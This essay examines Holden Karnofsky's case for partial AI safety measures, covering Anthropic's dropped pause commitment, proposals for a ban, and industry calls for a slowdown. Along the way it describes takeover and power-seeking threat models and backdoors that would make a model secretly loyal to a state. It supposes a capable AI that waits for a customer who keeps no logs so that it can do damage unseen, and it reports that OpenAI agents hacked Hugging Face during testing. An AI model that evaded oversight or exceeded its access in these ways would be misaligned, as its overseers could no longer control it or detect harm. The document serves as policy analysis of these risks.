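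The scenario also requires time, and Karnofsky was encouraged that AI had not jumped quickly from the level of a dull human to that of a genius and beyond, as some older forecasts suggested. By his count, researchers had already had two and a half years with models that were worth studying and could not take over. MIRI doubts that this can last, and points out that within a year, Go programs went from never beating a professional to never losing to one. It expects AIs to have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills, in which case there may never be a clear human-level phase.

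Even some pessimists think the length of the period with near-human AIs matters a lot. In the comments on *The Problem*, one reader guessed that three years of work with such AIs would make a takeover "3x less likely".

Karnofsky thought much less time might be enough. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction*, he allowed that there might be "mere months" between roughly human-level AI and something far more capable, but said a lot of work could get done in that time. He thought the danger would depend partly on whether AI research produced more AIs of about the same ability or much smarter ones. But he was counting on companies to spend a good part of those months on safety. The AIs that could do safety work could also speed up AI research, and a company in a race has a strong incentive to use them on its next model.

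### The weakest link

Even if safety measures work well, some companies may not use them. Wiblin worried that the outcome might depend on the worst frontier AI, regardless of what Anthropic and its imitators did. Karnofsky agreed that Anthropic would make little difference if nobody copied it. His argument was about a situation where most of the leading companies take at least modest precautions, a second group takes fewer, and a few irresponsible developers take none.

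In that case, he expects the side with most of the resources to win. Criminals don't usually bring down civilisation, even though police have to follow rules that criminals ignore. Well-behaved AIs would run most of the economy and could detect and obstruct the bad ones. He couldn't easily think of a historical case where the good side had 90% of the resources and the side with the other 10% destroyed everything. But it is hard to know how much to infer from history, because few people have ever had the means to destroy a civilisation.

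Wiblin's best counterexample was biological weapons. A terrorist can look for the model with the weakest safeguards, and one success might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Another was that if a reckless company's AI starts improving itself quickly, it might overtake everyone before they can react. A third was that countries might hand military power to unsafe AIs because they fear falling behind. Karnofsky accepted that bioweapons might be an exception and that there is a problem if the reckless companies aren't behind. He added that a careful company might just as well pull ahead.

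How much partial adoption of safety measures helps depends on whether someone is looking for the weakest company. Suppose each of ten companies has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by accident. The chance that none of them does is about 60%. If seven cut their risk to 1%, it rises to about 80%, even if the other three do nothing. But if a terrorist needs only one unguarded model and can find it, guarding nine out of ten barely lowers the risk.

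Karnofsky made a similar point about security. If three of ten companies with equally capable models made theft impossible, a state that wanted a model would steal it from one of the other seven, so the world would be hardly any safer until all ten were protected. Partial protection helps more against sabotage, such as adding a backdoor that makes a model secretly loyal to the state. If the state sabotaged the models at seven companies but failed at the other three, the world would still have three reliable sources of AI. Each additional company that resists sabotage helps, and if it can prove that its model is sound, customers can switch to it.

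This had led him to consider emphasizing theft less and sabotage more, including sabotage by AIs that help build their successors. The example depends on the ten models being about equally good. If one company is well ahead, protecting its model from theft could matter a lot. Three sound models are also much less useful if nobody can tell which ones they are.

Karnofsky's reply to the weakest-link objection also depends on his reply to Yudkowsky. Most resources are on the good side only if most powerful AIs aren't seeking power, and Karnofsky said we would be in "a whole tonne of trouble" if almost all of them were, even if their reasons differed. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject having superintelligences police one another. They say nobody knows how to make any superintelligence care about us, and that we would get only one chance to find out whether the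 arrangement works.

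## The case for a pause or a ban instead

Karnofsky's last premise is that people who refuse small measures while they wait for a complete solution give up a real gain. But most advocates of a halt object to the companies rather than to better filters or training methods. They accuse the companies of using modest safety work to excuse a race that nobody should be running. The premise therefore depends on whether the companies' measures make a halt harder to achieve.

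### What the critics want

MIRI wants an international halt, and in November 2025 its researchers published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit how much computing anyone could use to train a model, and would ban research that brings superintelligence closer. Because the parties would not trust each other, they would track AI chips and check how their owners use them. People could keep using today's AI.

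The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. According to the institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025), which covers eight AI companies, six employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI had signed, but none of those companies' leaders had. Of the eight chief executives, only Peng Zhang of z.AI, a Chinese company, had signed.

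In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. As Reason described it that November, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law, and Casar now prioritizes a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

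None of these proposals is a reply to Karnofsky, who would also prefer a pause if everyone thought as he does. Few people seem to have replied to the podcast interview itself, but some argued with him by name in February 2026, when he defended a change to Anthropic's responsible scaling policy.

### Working inside the race

Critics mainly object to the side effects of partial measures. A record of safety work makes a company look respectable to investors and politicians, and attracts employees who might otherwise campaign for regulation. When competition gets fiercer, the company can drop any safety measures that slow it down and keep the reputation and the staff.

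Some of the evidence comes from people who have left AI companies. Joe Benton worked on Anthropic's safety team until late August 2026. Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. He described colleagues who want to do right but feel trapped, because if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm.

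Benton wrote this days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns*). Coxon had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, and said both cared more about beating their rivals than about safety (Fortune, 2026).

Benton did not call for a ban. He thought even holding AI progress to its current pace "could be a win". He also wanted companies to report safety incidents and near misses, meet minimum standards and submit to independent checks. These are also partial measures, though outsiders would help enforce them. He next worked at METR, which had developed scaling policies with Karnofsky. His account is good evidence that competition weakens safety work, but he evidently doesn't think partial measures are useless.

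The objection about talent is harder to settle. Karnofsky suggested that of every ten very good people who care about safety, eight or nine should join the most responsible company they can find and one or two should go somewhere worse. If too many went to careless companies, he said, careful ones would lose their advantage in recruiting. He also thought slightly too much effort was going into federal policy, because Washington was not receptive, and he doubted more public warnings would achieve much. This advice could help keep Washington unreceptive, since politicians will hear less about the risks if the people who understand them best work for AI companies.

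In February 2026, one critic told Karnofsky that around 60% of the safety field's talent and money had moved into testing models and designing conditional commitments, leaving less for asking governments directly to slow AI down. Another reader thought this was overstated. The figure is a guess, and nobody knows how much the same people would have achieved as campaigners.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers complain that the company "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports the Center's three charges: Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage, it dropped its promises to pause, and it lobbied to weaken safety bills. More than 1,000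 people signed within a week, and the share sale raised over $81 billion, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

The signers include Nate Soares of MIRI and the heads of the campaign groups PauseAI and ControlAI. They also include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, so the statement is not a joint call for a pause. It is about what Anthropic gains from its reputation, and doesn't address whether any particular safety measure works. That gain is hard to measure. Investors would probably have paid a great deal for a company with such good models even if it had never mentioned safety.

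Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the company's strategy as a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that once a few recruits have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

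Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes it can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher whose report Karnofsky draws on, is closer to the critics. He left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 to work on Claude's character. In an essay about the move, he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in the double digits and said no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He took the job anyway because he expected his own work there to do more good than harm.

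Karnofsky also wants more caution than Amodei does, and critics have pressed him on this. One replied that political will doesn't just come from outside, and that Anthropic should tell the public that a pause is possible and desirable. Karnofsky had already said in the interview that asking for a policy doesn't reliably make it more likely. He thought that if Anthropic had backed a licensing system for AI, it would have lost credibility without getting one. This is a fair defence of a company that keeps quiet about a pause, but it is weaker when the company's chief executive argues against one.

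### Is the race a coordination problem?

Many people who are worried about AI think the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each company would rather have everyone slow down than have everyone race, but each is better off racing whatever the others do. If so, an enforceable agreement to slow down would benefit them all.

Karnofsky finds this view "really weird" because he thinks too many of the people building AI would rather have everyone race. Some don't believe in the risks, and a few might happily accept a 10% chance of destroying the world for a 10% chance at the most successful business in history. You can't make a deal with them by offering to slow down, because they don't want a slowdown. He compared the situation to fighting back when tigers attack you in the wilderness, which isn't defecting in a prisoner's dilemma.

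Karnofsky imagined everyone who shares his fears leaving the AI companies at once. AI progress would slow a little because fewer people would be working on it, but the companies that remained would get the investment and much of the talent. He would welcome the delay but thought the overall result would be bad. Wiblin suggested the dilemma had been more real around 2019, when there were only a few serious AI companies and their leaders were more worried. Karnofsky partly agreed, but thought even an earlier exit would have caused only a moderate delay, at a time when safety researchers had less use for it.

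Wiblin also wondered whether some leaders were privately more worried than they let on. Karnofsky said that if everyone suddenly said what they really thought, "it would change almost nothing". He would be very surprised if Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or the people building AI in China secretly wanted to slow down.

A year later, in July 2026, many employees of AI companies did speak up in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A copy of the signatory list posted by akrolsmir (2026) has 1,134 entries, some of them anonymous, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly half of the signatories worked at Anthropic, where Karnofsky would most have expected such views, but the wish to slow down extended well beyond that company.

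In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk backed him, as Axios reported that December. Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, democratic governments and industry would jointly control the pace of AI, and the United States would work with China on safety while keeping its restrictions on chip exports.

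Musk's support looks like what Karnofsky said would surprise him. Musk may not have felt this way in 2025, though, because there was much more to worry about by autumn 2026. That summer, for example, OpenAI's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A company also gives up little by supporting a slowdown that applies to everyone, and a company that has fallen behind might benefit. Still, Karnofsky seems to have underestimated how many people in the industry would publicly support slower progress under the right conditions.

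His prediction that candour would change little has been more accurate so far. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and a White House accord recommended similar steps for the industry. The United States had also agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. These are real changes, but none limits how fast a company can develop AI. Amodei was still proposing speed limits as future legislation, and wrote that "everything is happening faster". Anthropic and OpenAI were spending heavily on more capable models as they prepared to sell shares, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* (2026).

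One reason may be that antitrust law keeps companies from making the deal themselves. Benton points out that if they agreed to restrain themselves together, they would risk prosecution or lawsuits. An Anthropic spokesperson told City AM that the company wanted a "lawful, verifiable way" for the industry to pace its releases. Some of what looks like unwillingness to slow down could therefore be a coordination problem that governments could fix.

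Even if Karnofsky is right about rival companies, his argument works only against a voluntary pause. A law can slow down companies that would rather race, just as it can stop a factory from polluting when the owner doesn't care about pollution. Karnofsky agrees that regulation is the right tool. He and the advocates of a ban disagree mainly about how likely governments are to act, and what to do until they do.

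### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Responsible scaling policies are the clearest case of a safety measure giving way to competition. In one of Karnofsky's examples, once an AI can do AI research on its own, its developer must be able to argue publicly that the developer has contained the risk of a power-seeking AI. If the developer can't, it hopes to pause.

In 2023, Karnofsky hoped that a public target would embarrass companies into working harder on safety, and that regulators could borrow from the results. He says the main purpose was never to make one company stop while the others carried on. METR's original proposal allowed a company to go ahead with an unprotected model if competitors were doing the same with equally capable ones, as long as it was open about the danger.

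Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, and many people read it as a promise to stop if the company couldn't meet its own standards, whatever its rivals did. By July 2025, Karnofsky thought such promises were a mistake, and said "we do need to get rid of some of this unilateral pause stuff". He thought that if Anthropic paused while others went ahead, it would lose its place at the frontier and might barely reduce the risk. He preferred targets that were difficult but achievable, like the one that had led to Anthropic's weapons filters.

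Karnofsky does not rule out stopping. Speaking for himself, he said that if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would want no part in building it. If its intentions were unclear, he would ask whether a pause would persuade governments or other companies to act, or they would laugh and keep racing.

He also conceded that if all the leading companies had these policies, and each went ahead only because the others might, this "should be a solvable problem". His case for dropping the promise therefore holds only if at least a couple of serious competitors would race regardless.

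On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for the company's own safety work, and risk reports with provisions for outside review. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and Karnofsky's boss, told Time that unilateral promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

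Karnofsky, who had advocated the change, published his own explanation the same day. The old policy seemed to require Anthropic to protect its most advanced models from theft by foreign states, and the company's leaders thought they might build models that needed such protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the rule also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous enough to trigger it.

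GovAI, a research organisation, describes Anthropic's main justification as a collective action problem, because the total risk depends on what every developer does. This is hard to reconcile with Karnofsky's view of the race, though he can reply that an agreement wouldn't help if some rivals don't want one. But a company that would gladly slow down if everyone else did would give the same reason Kaplan gave, and an outsider can't easily tell the two situations apart. The Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* warns of a "vicious cycle" in which weaker commitments speed up AI development, and faster development gives companies a reason to weaken their commitments further.

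Critics were also angry that Anthropic had broken its promise. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the abandoned commitments included one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous, though he notes that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when the company made them. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself.

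Others raised this with Karnofsky directly. One critic said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said people had relied on it when choosing jobs. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom, and that his own earlier writing generally discussed escape clauses. The record supports him about his own position, but that is of little help to anyone who relied on what Anthropic's staff told them.

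Karnofsky had always expected the policies to change a lot. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, was Anthropic's fourth revision of the new policy. His critics reply that a promise a company can rewrite whenever it becomes inconvenient isn't a commitment. They were right that a voluntary policy would not stop a company in a race. But the same policy had also produced the weapons filters, which remained after Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. Competition seems to have removed the most burdensome part of the policy while leaving the less burdensome filters in place.

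### Keeping the evidence

Karnofsky's best example of how company measures and campaigns for strict rules can help each other is about keeping records.

People who want strict regulation often expect it to follow an "AI Chernobyl", a disaster bad enough to make governments act. Karnofsky worries that such a disaster could happen without anyone realising that an AI had caused it. Many business customers have agreements that require the AI company to delete every conversation, so even a court couldn't obtain it. If an AI working for one of these customers used an employee's password to do serious damage, investigators would see the employee's account but find no record of the AI's instructions or actions. A capable AI might even work out which customers keep no records and wait to act until it was working for one of them.

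He compared this to COVID. He doubts that the virus came from a laboratory, but he thinks the world might have reacted differently if it had and everyone had known. Without clear evidence, people still argue about what happened.

Keeping the records is technically easy, but customers have good reasons to want privacy. Karnofsky suggested storing the records securely for a limited time, or letting customers choose to share some data in return for a higher usage limit. He thought this rather dull work might matter most to people with "very extreme views" about how much regulation AI needs, because they are the ones counting on some event to change politicians' minds.

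The attack on Hugging Face became public partly because OpenAI's models carried it out during OpenAI's own testing, and the company disclosed it. Benton fears that a company could lose control of its systems without the public finding out. If he is right, stored logs will do little to help campaigners unless companies must also report what the logs contain.
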